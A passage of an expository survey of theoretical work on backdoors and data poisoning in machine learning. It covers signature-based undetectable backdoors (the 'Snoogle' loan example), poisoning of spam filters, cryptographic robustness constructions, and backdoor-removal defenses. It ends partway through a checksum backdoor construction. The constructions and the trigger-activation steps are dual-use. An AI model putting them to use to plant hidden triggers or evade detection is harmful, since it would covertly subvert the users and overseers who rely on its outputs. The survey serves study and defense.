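# Undetectable backdoors and data poisoning in machine learning: the roles of computational hardness and excess capacity

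## What a backdoor is and what would count as a guarantee against one

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that changes the model's output on inputs carrying a particular feature, the trigger, and leaves its output on ordinary inputs unchanged. Anyone who knows the trigger can steer the model, which seems to work normally for everyone else. Most research on backdoors is experimental. One group publishes a way to hide a trigger, another publishes a detector that finds it, and a later attack gets past the detector. A smaller body of theory is about whether anyone could prove that a trained model has no backdoor. The answers depend on which problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm, and on how much spare capacity a learning method has to memorise behaviour that never shows up on real data.

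*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that hires an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount and decides whether to approve the loan. The bank tests it on applications that it kept out of the training data and finds it as accurate as Snoogle promised. But Snoogle has built in a rule that responds to the last few digits of the loan amount. For a fee, Snoogle tells a customer who would be refused at 20,000 dollars to ask for, say, 20,013 dollars instead, and the classifier approves the loan.

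The bank's accuracy test will almost certainly not expose the backdoor. If one genuine application in a billion happens to carry the trigger, a test of 10,000 applications has about a one in 100,000 chance of including one, and even then the result would look like an ordinary mistake. The bank could try small changes to applications and watch for sudden approvals, but it does not know which changes to try.

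Formally, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first replaces honest training and returns a classifier and a secret backdoor key. The second takes any input and the key, and returns a nearby input on which the classifier gives the opposite answer. The trigger can therefore differ from customer to customer, but the trigger rule, the function that determines whether an input activates the backdoor, stays fixed. This rule may be as simple as the presence of one odd word, or it may be a mathematical relation between the digits of the loan amount and the rest of the form.

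### Three attacks and the routes they use

Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which researchers had studied for years before the theory of backdoors began. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a trained classifier errs on it. The classifier was trained honestly, and anyone may exploit the weak spots that training happened to leave. A backdoor of Snoogle's kind is planted deliberately, and using it requires the key. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a trainer can plant one even where the honest training method guarantees a classifier with no adversarial examples. Activating a backdoor can also take a smaller change to the input than creating an adversarial example. For inputs with $d$ coordinates, they put the change needed for a naturally occurring adversarial example at about $\sqrt{d}$ and the change needed to activate their backdoor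 at about $d^{\varepsilon}$ for some small $\varepsilon$. With 10,000 coordinates and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these are roughly 100 and 2.5.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds corrupted examples to the training data and has no other access to training. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) uses a spam filter as its example. The attacker takes emails that the user would regard as spam, adds a small mark such as an invisible pixel or a special character, labels them "not spam" and adds them to the training set. The filter learns to connect the mark with the label, so the attacker can then get most spam through by adding the mark. Unmarked mail is classified as before, and the filter also scores well on the corrupted training set, so neither test accuracy nor training accuracy reveals the attack. Manoj and Blum formally define the trigger as a patch function, a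 map on inputs that leaves the true label unchanged, just as spam remains spam when an invisible pixel is added.

An attacker who trains the model has far more control. Snoogle handles the data, runs the algorithm, supplies the random numbers and delivers the finished weights, the numerical parameters that determine what the model computes. Real customers are exposed in much the same way. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points to the industry's growing dependence on third-party datasets, pretrained models and rented computing. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that only a few laboratories train the large general-purpose models on which others build.

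In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) sorts earlier work by installation channel, the route by which the attacker's information gets into the model. The narrowest channel is the labels, where the attacker chooses the answers attached to the training examples and only those answers carry information about the trigger rule. The channel is wider if the attacker also tailors the training inputs to a secret. Training randomness is another channel, because many training methods start from random numbers, and a dishonest trainer can substitute numbers that only look random. The trainer can also skip learning and write the rule directly into the weights. Kaneko also lists a secret supplied with the input when the model runs and an outside service that the model consults.

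Each theorem on backdoors holds for only some of these channels. A proof that poisoned labels cannot install a certain kind of trigger does not protect the bank if Snoogle can edit the weights. The bank is also not safe if it dictates the training data and makes Snoogle prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on them. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for one family of models, Snoogle can still plant a backdoor by controlling the random numbers used in training.

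### What a learner can promise

Learning theory measures a classifier by its risk, the probability that it errs on a new example from the same source as the real data. If the loan classifier misjudges three of every hundred new applications, its risk is 0.03.

A learner chooses its classifier from a hypothesis class, a set of candidate rules. A simple example is the class of rules of the form "approve if income is at least $c$". The standard learning rule, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks a hypothesis with the fewest errors on the training set. Suppose the bank's records show refusals at incomes of 20,000 and 30,000 and approvals at 50,000 and 60,000. Every cut-off above 30,000 and up to 50,000 classifies these records correctly, so ERM may return any of them. The records contain no incomes between 30,000 and 50,000, so an attacker who can influence which of these cut-offs is chosen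 can do so without reducing training accuracy.

A class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension roughly measures how much freedom of this kind it has. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Income cut-offs have VC dimension 1, because a cut-off can be set to approve or refuse any single applicant, but no cut-off approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer. Straight-line boundaries on a chart of income against age have VC dimension 3. They can label three points in all eight ways, provided the points do not lie on one line, but they cannot label any four points in all sixteen ways.

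The usual guarantee for a learner is that it is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a PAC learner returns a hypothesis whose risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the best available. The number of examples it needs grows only polynomially with the VC dimension, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$. For example, suppose that the true income rule is a cut-off, and that the learner returns the lowest income approved in its records. The returned cut-off has a risk above 5% only if none of the $n$ records came from the 5% of applicants just above the true cut-off, which has probability $0.95^n$. Ninety records bring this probability below 1%, so they are enough for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$.

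The PAC standard limits a classifier's risk, which is its average error with each input weighted by how often it occurs. Triggered inputs almost never occur until the attacker starts sending them, so a classifier can comfortably meet the standard and still have a backdoor. Ruling out a backdoor requires a different kind of guarantee, and much of the theory borrows its tools for that from cryptography.

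### What an attacker or a tester can compute

Cryptographers count an algorithm as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size $n$. At $n = 128$, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps needs about two million, which a laptop can complete at once, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs more than $10^{38}$, which no machine will ever complete. A bounded attacker has only polynomial time, while an unbounded attacker has no such limit. This distinction makes most encryption possible. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, give the standard example of encrypting messages with a much shorter key. Every method that does this is insecure against an unbounded attacker, but such methods can be secure against bounded ones, which is enough for most purposes.

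Even when a scheme is secure against a bounded attacker, the attacker usually has a tiny chance of success, since it might guess the key. A probability is negligible if, as $n$ grows, it eventually falls below $1/p(n)$ for every polynomial $p$. The chance $2^{-n}$ of guessing an $n$-bit key in one try is negligible, but $1/n^{10}$ is not. The standard is this strict so that an attacker who tries a polynomial number of times still has only a negligible chance of success.

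The hardness comes from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but, on average, infeasible to invert. Multiplying two large primes is the familiar candidate. A computer finds the product in an instant, but nobody has published an efficient method for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from it. Nobody has proved that any one-way function exists, so theorems that assume this kind of hardness are conditional. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) likewise states that no statistical defence can expose the backdoor it implements unless the underlying hardness assumption is false.

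Cryptographers can build a digital signature scheme from any one-way function. The scheme has a secret key that produces a short tag for any message and a public key that lets anyone check the tag. For example, a phone maker signs each software update with its secret key, and every phone uses the public key to check the tag and refuses the update if the check fails. A bounded attacker who has collected valid tags for many messages of its own choosing has only a negligible chance of producing a valid tag for a new message. An unbounded attacker can find one by trying every possible tag. Signatures thus create a set of inputs that anyone can recognise but only the key holder can produce, and a good backdoor trigger needs nearly the same properties.

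The definition of "undetectable" compares two distributions, the models that honest training produces and the models that the dishonest trainer produces. It compares distributions because training is random, so the bank has no single clean model to check its own against. The two distributions are statistically indistinguishable if even a tester with unlimited computing power, given one model, could hardly do better than guess which distribution it came from. The measure of closeness is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For example, tosses of a fair coin and of a coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time are at distance 0.001. A small distance limits how much any observable property of the models can differ. Bogdanov and colleagues note that if an honest model has 99% accuracy and the distance is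 $\varepsilon$, the backdoored one has accuracy of at least 99% minus $\varepsilon$.

Computational indistinguishability is weaker because it allows the distributions to be far apart, as long as every polynomial-time tester has only a negligible advantage in distinguishing them. For example, suppose a generator stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits. An unbounded tester can list all $2^{128}$ possible outputs and check whether a given string is among them, which a truly random string almost certainly is not. An efficient tester doesn't have time to list them all, and if the generator is secure, there is no shortcut.

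Whether a tester can detect a backdoor also depends on the tester's access to the model. With black-box access, the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, as it would through a web service. With white-box access, it has the full description of the model, including the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues use these terms for the access of the user looking for the backdoor, whereas security papers often use them for what the attacker knows. If Snoogle adds a signature check to the loan classifier, a black-box tester would have to forge a signature to notice anything, while someone reading the model's description may find the check itself. A backdoor is white-box undetectable only if no efficient tester who can see the full description can tell the model from an honest one.

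### Four guarantees a user might want

Ideally, the bank would have a proof that nobody can plant a trigger. Manoj and Blum show that such proofs exist for learning problems where the hypothesis class lacks the capacity to memorize arbitrary labels away from the real data. The guarantee protects against a poisoner who can only add training examples, but not against a trainer like Snoogle.

Failing that, the bank might settle for a test that detects a planted backdoor by examining the model, but the main results on such tests are negative. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect certain backdoors. They conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor, which is fair as a statement about worst cases. Many cruder backdoors remain detectable, so a detector that catches them is still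 worth running.

The bank could try to recognise a trigger when somebody uses it, instead of judging the model in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game. The attacker picks a function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and then alters the function at that input and almost nowhere else. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which. Because the defender has a specific input to examine, which someone testing only the model lacks, the impossibility of detecting backdoors in models does not settle whether the defender can win. Choosing the trigger at random restricts the attacker, but without this rule the original and altered functions could swap roles, and no defence would be possible.

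The bank might also not care whether there was ever a backdoor, as long as none remains. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there were none. In their example, a tax authority buys a model to screen filings for fraud. The model is 90% accurate, but its maker sells tax evaders small changes to the spelling of their address, such as "133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street", that get a fraudulent filing approved. For certain kinds of task, they can cleanse such a model without looking for the backdoor. This requires an assumption about the true answers, for instance that they lie close to a linear function of the input, but no assumption about the model itself that the user cannot check.

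A defender who fails at one of these goals may still succeed at another. A backdoor that no efficient tester can detect may still be removable, or the defender may be able to recognize inputs that trigger it when they arrive. Kaneko distinguishes a further goal, reconstructing the trigger rule from examples of inputs that do and do not activate the backdoor. Knowing the rule, unlike finding a single trigger, would let a defender block triggers the attacker has not yet sent.

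The oldest of the cryptographic results, by Garg and colleagues, concerns adversarial examples rather than backdoors. In their setting, the training is honest, and the attacker receives a fresh test example and may alter a limited number of its characters. They define computational risk as how often a computationally bounded attacker can force an error, and ask how far it can fall below the success rate of an unbounded attacker. Their classifier defends against the attacker by checking a digital signature on each input. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues used much the same check to build a backdoor into a classifier.

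## How cryptographic hardness can protect a classifier from adversarial examples

Garg and colleagues define robustness through a game between a challenger and an attacker, as cryptographers usually do for security. The challenger draws $m$ labelled examples and trains a classifier $h$ on them. It then draws a fresh example, with input $x$ and true label $y$, and gives it to the attacker. The attacker can query $h$ and draw more examples from the same source before returning an input $x'$. If the attacker has changed the input, it wins when the Hamming distance between $x$ and $x'$ (the number of positions in which they differ) is at most the attacker's budget $b$, and $h(x')$ is neither $y$ nor a special reject symbol, $\star$.

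The classifier can output the reject symbol $\star$ to flag an input as tampered with instead of labelling it, much as a bank might send back a loan form that looks altered. The attacker loses if its altered input gets a $\star$. If the attacker returns $x$ unchanged, it wins whenever $h(x)$ differs from $y$, including when $h(x) = \star$. If a $\star$ on an unchanged input did not count as an error, a classifier that rejected everything would be perfectly robust.

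The adversarial risk of a classifier is the highest probability of winning that any attacker in a given class can reach. For an attacker who never changes anything, this is just the ordinary risk. A classifier has computational risk at most $R(n)$ against budget $b(n)$ if every attacker of polynomial size satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{attacker wins}] \le R(n) + \mathrm{negl}(n),$$

where $n$ sets the length of the inputs and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ is a negligible function. Without the limit on size, the definition gives the information-theoretic risk, which counts every adversarial example that exists, even one that nobody could find in the lifetime of the universe. Garg and colleagues point out that work on provable robustness had until then dealt only with this stricter kind. They also note that when the learner and the data source are efficient, so is the challenger. Anyone who claims to have broken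 such a classifier can therefore prove it by playing the game and winning.

### Signing every input

The main construction adds digital signatures to an existing learning task. The original task has $d$-bit inputs and a classifier $h$ that errs on a fraction $\alpha$ of fresh inputs, but an attacker who may flip $b$ bits can make it err much more often. In the new task, each input carries a signature and the classifier rejects any input whose signature is invalid, so an attacker who changes the input has to forge a new signature.

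The simplest way to do this would use one key pair for the whole task. Garg and colleagues give two reasons against it. The learner would need to know the public key, which is extra information beyond the training examples, and if extra information were allowed, one could simply hand the learner a robust classifier. Also, nobody without the secret key could produce new examples, whereas in an ordinary learning problem the data source has no secrets. They therefore generate a new key pair for every example:

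1. Draw an input $x$ and its label $y$ from the original task.
2. Generate a fresh secret key and public key.
3. Sign $x$ with the secret key, which gives a signature $\sigma$ of $\ell(n)$ bits.
4. Encode the public key with an error-correcting code, which gives a string of $n$ bits.
5. Output $x$, $\sigma$ and the encoded key as the new input, with the old label $y$.

The new classifier decodes the public key and uses it to check $\sigma$ against $x$. If the signature is valid, it returns $h(x)$, and otherwise it returns $\star$.

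Because the fresh public key is now part of the input, an attacker could replace it with one whose secret key the attacker knows, and then sign anything. The error-correcting code guards against this by adding redundancy to the public key, so that a decoder can recover the original even after someone has changed a constant fraction of the encoded bits. Garg and colleagues call this fraction the error rate. An attacker with a budget of at most the error rate times $n$ cannot make the classifier decode a different key.

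The proof that the classifier resists bounded attackers goes roughly as follows. Suppose the attacker stays within that budget and gets a label other than $\star$. Then the classifier must have decoded the original key and found a valid signature under it. If the attacker changed $x$, it has produced a valid signature on a new message, which a bounded attacker can do with only negligible probability. If it changed only the signature or the encoded key, the classifier returns $h(x)$, which is wrong with probability $\alpha$, as it was before the attack. The computational risk is therefore at most $\alpha$.

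None of this stops an unbounded attacker. It can look for an input $x'$ within $b$ flips of $x$ that fools the original classifier $h$, then try every signature until one is valid for $x'$. It leaves the key alone, so it changes at most $b + \ell(n)$ bits in total. With a budget of $b + \ell(n)$, it therefore does as well against the new classifier as it would against $h$ with a budget of $b$.

For example, suppose the encoded key has 10,000 bits, the error rate is 0.1, the signature has 400 bits, and five flips are enough to fool the original classifier. A bounded attacker fails even with 1,000 flips, except on inputs the classifier already gets wrong or in the negligibly likely event that it forges a signature. An unbounded attacker needs at most 405 flips, but may have to search through $2^{400}$ candidate signatures to find them.

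The signature has to be short because every signature bit the unbounded attacker changes counts toward the size of its perturbation. Garg and colleagues use signatures whose length grows only as a power of $\log n$. Such signatures exist if some one-way functions are exponentially hard to invert, which is a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions.

The protection is rather blunt. If the inputs in the example are black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, each has only 784 bits, so a budget of 1,000 flips would let the attacker replace the whole image. The attack would still fail, because any change to the image invalidates the signature. The classifier rejects every altered image, even one with a single pixel flipped by accident, and is no better than before at reading distorted images.

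### Classifiers that must always answer

Some classifiers cannot refuse to label an input that looks suspicious. Garg and colleagues mention one that reads traffic signs in real time. For this case they give a second construction, in which the label is whether a valid signature is present.

The construction starts with strings $x$ labeled 0 or 1 equally often. Each example contains $x$ and a fresh public key, each encoded in $n$ bits with an error-correcting code. It also contains $n$ copies of a short string, which is a valid signature on $x$ if the label is 1 and a random string that is not a valid signature if the label is 0. The classifier decodes $x$ and the key, checks all $n$ copies, and outputs 1 if at least one is valid, so it makes no errors when there is no attacker.

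The $n$ copies protect the inputs with label 1, because an attacker must spoil every copy to turn a 1 into a 0. That takes at least $n$ flips, and the attacker is allowed only a fraction of $n$. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires a single valid signature, which a bounded attacker cannot forge. The computational risk is therefore zero, up to a negligible term. An unbounded attacker can find a valid signature by exhaustive search and write it over one copy, which takes at most $\ell(n)$ flips. This works on every input with label 0, so the risk rises to 1/2, the same as random guessing.

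With the same figures as before, each example would have 20,000 bits for the two encoded strings and four million for the 10,000 copies of a 400-bit signature. A computationally bounded attacker with 1,000 flips fails, while an unbounded one needs at most 400. Without the reject symbol, however, the construction can no longer be added to a classifier for an arbitrary task. Its classifier only checks signatures, a task with no use outside the proof.

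### Tasks that no efficient learner learns robustly

The wrapper produces a classifier that unbounded attackers can fool but bounded ones cannot. Hardness would be unnecessary if a better classifier for the same task stopped both, and Garg and colleagues concede that such a classifier often exists. If small changes never alter the true label, as with images that people read easily, then the true labelling is itself a robust classifier. But they can show that for some tasks no efficient learner finds a classifier that resists unbounded attackers. They rely here on a separate line of work, in which hardness limits the learner rather than the attacker.

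Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) began this line of work with *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*. They list four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation even with enough data, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. They give evidence against the second. If robust classifiers exist for a family of tasks, a learner can find one by choosing the candidate that makes the fewest errors under attack on the training set. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, though the search may take exponential time. To support the third reason, they construct a task that a simple linear rule solves when there is no attacker, but that a learner needs exponentially many steps to solve robustly. Their proof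 covers learners that work from statistical averages of the data, which include most standard methods but not all possible algorithms.

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, replaced that restriction with a cryptographic assumption. In their task, one class consists of random strings and the other of outputs of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one. Their generator uses a number $N = pq$, and anyone who knows the primes $p$ and $q$ can recognise its outputs. Each input also has an extra coordinate that reveals the label, so a learner that reads this coordinate is always right until an attacker overwrites it. The learner must then distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings without knowing the primes, which is infeasible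 under a standard assumption about squares modulo $N$.

It is less clear how robust a classifier that knows the primes can be in this task. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, observe that the primes help to recognise an intact output but not to repair a damaged one, so the classifier has to try every set of bits that the attacker may have flipped. A string of 1,000 bits has about 166 million sets of three bits, which is manageable, but more than $10^{23}$ sets of ten. The classifier is therefore efficient only against a fixed, small number of flips.

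Degwekar and colleagues fix this with an error-correcting code and need only ordinary one-way functions. Their pseudorandom function $F_k$ looks like a random function to anyone without the key $k$. An input of class 0 is the bit 0 followed by the encoding of $(z, F_k(z))$ for a random string $z$. An input of class 1 is the bit 1 followed by the encoding of $(z, 1 - F_k(z))$. The first bit again reveals the label. Someone who knows $k$ can ignore that bit, decode the rest and check whether the last decoded bit equals $F_k(z)$, even after an attacker has flipped one eighth of all the bits. Once an attacker has erased the first bit, a learner without $k$ can do no better than guess, because it would have to predict the pseudorandom function.

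Garg and colleagues apply their wrapper to a task of this kind. The classifier that resists bounded attackers only has to check the signature and read off the first bit, since an attacker who flips that bit invalidates the signature. An unbounded attacker can flip the bit and forge a new signature, which takes at most 401 flips with a 400-bit signature. Every efficiently learned classifier can then do no better than guess. Garg and colleagues state that the risk of such classifiers approaches 1. This is too strong for tasks with two equally common labels, since a classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time. The results they rely on support a risk of about 1/2, which still makes the classifiers useless.

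### What a gap would imply about hard problems

The constructions assume that certain problems are hard. Garg and colleagues also prove a converse, that if computationally bounded attackers do noticeably worse than unbounded ones, some problems must be hard. Suppose that an efficient learner has computational risk at most $\alpha$ and information-theoretic risk at least $\beta$, that the gap $\varepsilon = \beta - \alpha$ is at least one over some polynomial in $n$, and that one can efficiently draw examples and check distances. Then one can efficiently generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution, although no efficient algorithm finds a solution with more than negligible probability.

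The generator builds each formula from the security game. It draws a training set, trains a classifier $h$ on it and draws a fresh example $(x, y)$. It is easy to check whether an input $x'$ lies within the budget and $h$ misclassifies it. The Cook–Levin reduction, a standard method for turning any easily checked condition into a logical formula, therefore gives a formula whose solutions are the adversarial examples for $x$. A solution therefore exists with probability at least $\beta$. An efficient algorithm that solved the formulas would be an efficient attacker, so it succeeds with probability at most about $\alpha$.

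This gives formulas that are only somewhat hard, and many of them may have no solution. To widen the gap, the generator combines $n/\varepsilon^2$ independent formulas into one, which has a solution if at least a fraction $(\alpha+\beta)/2$ of them have solutions. For example, if $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $n = 100$, the generator combines 625 formulas, and at least 188 of them must have solutions. About 312 do, so the combined formula almost certainly has a solution too. An algorithm that attacks the formulas one at a time would solve only about 62.

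An algorithm might do better by working on all the formulas together, so the proof must cover that case too. Suppose some efficient algorithm solved the combined formula with probability above $1 - \varepsilon/3$. Given a single formula to solve, one could hide it at a random place among freshly generated ones and run the algorithm on the whole set. The algorithm cannot distinguish the planted formula from the others, so it would solve that one with probability at least about $\alpha + \varepsilon/2 - \varepsilon/3 = \alpha + \varepsilon/6$, which is more than any efficient attacker can achieve. Every efficient algorithm therefore fails on the combined formula with probability at least $\varepsilon/3$. The generator then requires solutions to many independent combined formulas at once, and a standard result on repeated puzzles implies that an efficient algorithm's chance of success is negligible.

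Such formulas are not enough for cryptography. A one-way function requires a way to produce a hard problem together with its solution, as multiplying two known primes produces a number along with its factors. The generator here produces only the formula, because the solution is an adversarial example, which is hard to find. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a gap between bounded and unbounded attackers also yields one-way functions. Their constructions need one-way functions, so they assume more than they show to be necessary.

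Degwekar and colleagues obtain one-way functions from a related situation, in which an efficient robust classifier exists but no efficient learner finds it. Their definition requires a single efficient attacker whose altered inputs defeat every efficient learner. One can therefore draw a labelled example and run the attacker on it, which gives a hard problem with a known answer. They would be very surprised if ordinary tasks such as image classification produced cryptography, and they see this as a reason for optimism that when a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient way to learn it may exist but not yet have been discovered. This argument depends on their definition, which they acknowledge is demanding. On a natural task, every efficient learner might be vulnerable to some attack even though no single attacker defeats them all.

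### Where bounded attackers always succeed

A year earlier, two of the same researchers had reached a much less hopeful result. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, consider inputs whose $n$ coordinates are statistically independent of one another, such as strings of random bits. Mathematicians call this a product distribution. It was already known that for such inputs, almost every point lies within about $\sqrt{n}$ changes of any sizeable set, including the set of inputs on which a classifier errs. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody show that an attacker can find these changes in polynomial time. If the classifier errs on a fraction $\mu$ of inputs, the attacker can raise this to any $\rho < 1$ by changing, on average, at most

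$$b = \frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n \ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

coordinates. It only has to query the classifier and the true labelling and to draw samples from the data source.

The attacker goes through the coordinates in order and keeps an estimate of the probability that the classifier will err if the remaining coordinates are random. It gets the estimate by filling them in at random many times and counting the errors. If some value of the current coordinate would raise the estimate by at least a threshold $\tau$, the attacker uses that value. If the existing value would lower the estimate by $\tau$ or more, the attacker replaces it with one that lowers it little or not at all. Otherwise it leaves the coordinate alone.

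For a target of 99% error, the threshold $\tau$ is about $\mu/(4.4\sqrt{n})$, and higher targets need a lower threshold. On average, each replacement raises the estimate by at least about $\tau$ compared with leaving the coordinate alone. The estimate cannot exceed 1, so the attacker makes at most about $1/\tau$ replacements, which is of the order of $\sqrt{n}/\mu$. When the attacker leaves a coordinate alone, the estimate changes by less than $\tau$, with no downward tendency. Over $n$ such steps, these changes typically add up to about $\tau\sqrt{n}$, which is less than a quarter of the starting value $\mu$, so the estimate rarely falls to 0. After the last coordinate, the estimate must be 0 or 1, because the classifier either errs or does not, so it is nearly always 1.

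The bound matters mostly for very long inputs. With a million coordinates and an initial error of 10%, the attacker can reach 99% error by changing about 46,000 coordinates, or 4.6% of the input. With an initial error of 1%, the bound rises to about 460,000 coordinates, nearly half the input. At that same initial error, the bound exceeds the length of any input shorter than about 212,000 coordinates and so guarantees nothing. The proven limit on the running time is also high, growing with the twelfth power of $n$. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody left open whether efficient attackers can start from much smaller errors. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) addresses that question and gives an optimal version of the result for Hamming distance.

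This is consistent with the signature constructions, because the coordinates of a signed input are far from independent. The attack assumes that changing one coordinate leaves the others as plausible as before, but changing one bit of $x$ invalidates the signature, which the classifier detects. Garg and colleagues' result thus depends on a data source whose coordinates have strong dependencies that are easy to check and hard to imitate.

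The same method also gives a poisoning attack, for which the independence assumption is much easier to meet. Learning theory normally assumes that training examples are drawn independently, so a training set of $m$ examples comes from a product distribution with $m$ coordinates. The individual examples can take any form, including images, text and signed inputs. The attacker replaces examples instead of adding them, and every replacement has the correct label, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. The attacker can also make the replacements as the data arrive, without knowing later examples.

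Mahloujifar and Mahmoody prove that this attacker can make a deterministic, efficient learner fail on a chosen input. The formula for the budget is the same, with $m$ in place of $n$ and with $\mu$ as the probability that the learner gets the input wrong after training on clean data. If $\mu$ is 10% and there are a million examples, about 46,000 replacements raise it to 99%. The attacker can also target the classifier's overall accuracy. The attack runs in polynomial time, so no computational hardness assumption can protect the learner from it. But the attack needs an existing chance of error. If the learner gets the chosen input right after almost every clean training set, the budget becomes too large to be meaningful, and a fixed classifier that ignores its training data, like the ones in Garg and colleagues' theorems, cannot be poisoned.

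### Signed data and natural tasks

The main limitation of the signature constructions is that they change the data to suit the proof. Natural data, such as photographs and loan applications, do not include a signature and an encoded key. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that one might call the result ad hoc, and they list natural problems such as image classification as an open question. They reply that nobody had previously proved that hardness could help robust learning in any task. They also argue that the idea might carry over to natural problems, because the number of ways to alter an input grows exponentially with its length, and a computationally bounded attacker can try only a small fraction of them.

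Adding signatures to real data would not be enough to make the guarantee useful, because it counts changes to the key as well as to the image when measuring distance. Anyone can generate a fresh key pair, so an attacker can take an image, flip the five pixels that fool the original classifier, sign the result with their own key and submit it with that key attached. The classifier will accept the signature. In the example with a 10,000-bit encoded key, this changes roughly 5,000 bits of the key, far more than the budget of 1,000, so it does not count as an attack in the game, even though the two images differ in only five pixels. A system for real use would need a signer whom the classifier trusts, such as a camera with a built-in secret key. The signature would then show where the image came from, but the classifier itself would be as easy to fool as before.

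A more recent result also applies to natural tasks, but answers a somewhat different question. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study attackers who may send any inputs, not just small changes to a given one. The defender answers a batch of inputs and can flag suspicious ones, which plays a similar role to the reject symbol. They prove that every learnable classification task has either an attack that works against all sufficiently small defenders or a defence that works against all sufficiently small attackers. "Sufficiently small" means roughly that the losing side has less than $\sqrt{S}$ computing resources when the winning side uses $S$.

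The theorem covers image classification, provided that a small enough learner can master it, but does not establish which of the two alternatives holds there. Its guarantees are also modest. With one choice of constants, the attack causes errors on at least 10% of its inputs, while the defender flags them at a rate within 0.01 of the rate for natural inputs. If a defence exists instead, it either keeps the error on the attacker's inputs to 25% or flags them at a rate that differs from the natural one by at least 0.00005. The defender must also have far more computing power than the attackers it resists. Garg and colleagues' classifier needs only enough to check a signature, and it withstands every polynomial-time attacker who stays within the budget. Gluch and colleagues do not show that any natural task allows a defence that needs so little computing power.

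## How the same signature check becomes a backdoor

In the construction by Garg and colleagues, a valid signature shows that nobody has changed the input. Each example has its own key pair, and nobody keeps the secret key. Goldwasser and colleagues use the same check to plant a backdoor in a classifier. The trainer generates a single key pair, builds the public key into the classifier and keeps the secret key. Ordinary inputs carry no valid signature, so the classifier labels them as usual. When an input carries one, the classifier gives whatever answer the signer chose.

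Goldwasser and colleagues write that their construction uses signatures to create adversarial examples, whereas Garg and colleagues use signatures to mitigate them. Unlike the defence, the backdoor does not need data that come with signatures, so Snoogle, the dishonest trainer in the loan example, can add it to a classifier for any task with long enough inputs. Snoogle also needs only one key pair because, as the learner, it already knows the public key.

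### The definition of a backdoor

In the formal definition, the algorithm that replaces honest training is Backdoor, and the one that triggers inputs is Activate. Backdoor takes examples from the data source and a security parameter $n$, which sets how hard the scheme is to break, and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and the backdoor key. Activate uses the key to turn an input $x$ into an input $x'$ such that

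$$\|x - x'\| \le \gamma \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x),$$

where the two labels are $-1$ and $1$, and $\gamma$ limits the size of the change under some chosen measure of distance. This must hold for every $x$ in a specified set, which may include all inputs. For models that return a score between $-1$ and $1$, Activate also takes a target of $-1$ or $1$, and the score on $x'$ must come within $\beta$ of it. Snoogle would prefer this second version, because its customers want an approval and not simply the opposite of whatever the bank would have decided.

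These conditions don't require a backdoor to be secret. A classifier that approved every loan application for an amount ending in 13 would have a backdoor for all the applications it normally refuses. Undetectability is a separate condition, which must hold for every data source.

### A checksum that ordinary inputs almost never satisfy

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a version of the backdoor that uses no cryptography. The trainer divides the input's coordinates into $n$ groups and picks a secret string of $n$ random bits, one per group. A group matches its bit if the number of non-negative coordinates in it is odd when the bit is 1, or even when the bit is 0. The checksum holds when every group matches. The network computes the checksum alongside the original classifier, and outputs the sign of one designated coordinate if the checksum holds and the classifier's answer otherwise.

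To trigger the backdoor, the attacker sets the designated coordinate to the desired answer, then flips the sign of one coordinate in each group that does not match. This takes at most $n+1$ flips. About half the groups already match by chance, so a 20-bit checksum typically takes about ten flips.

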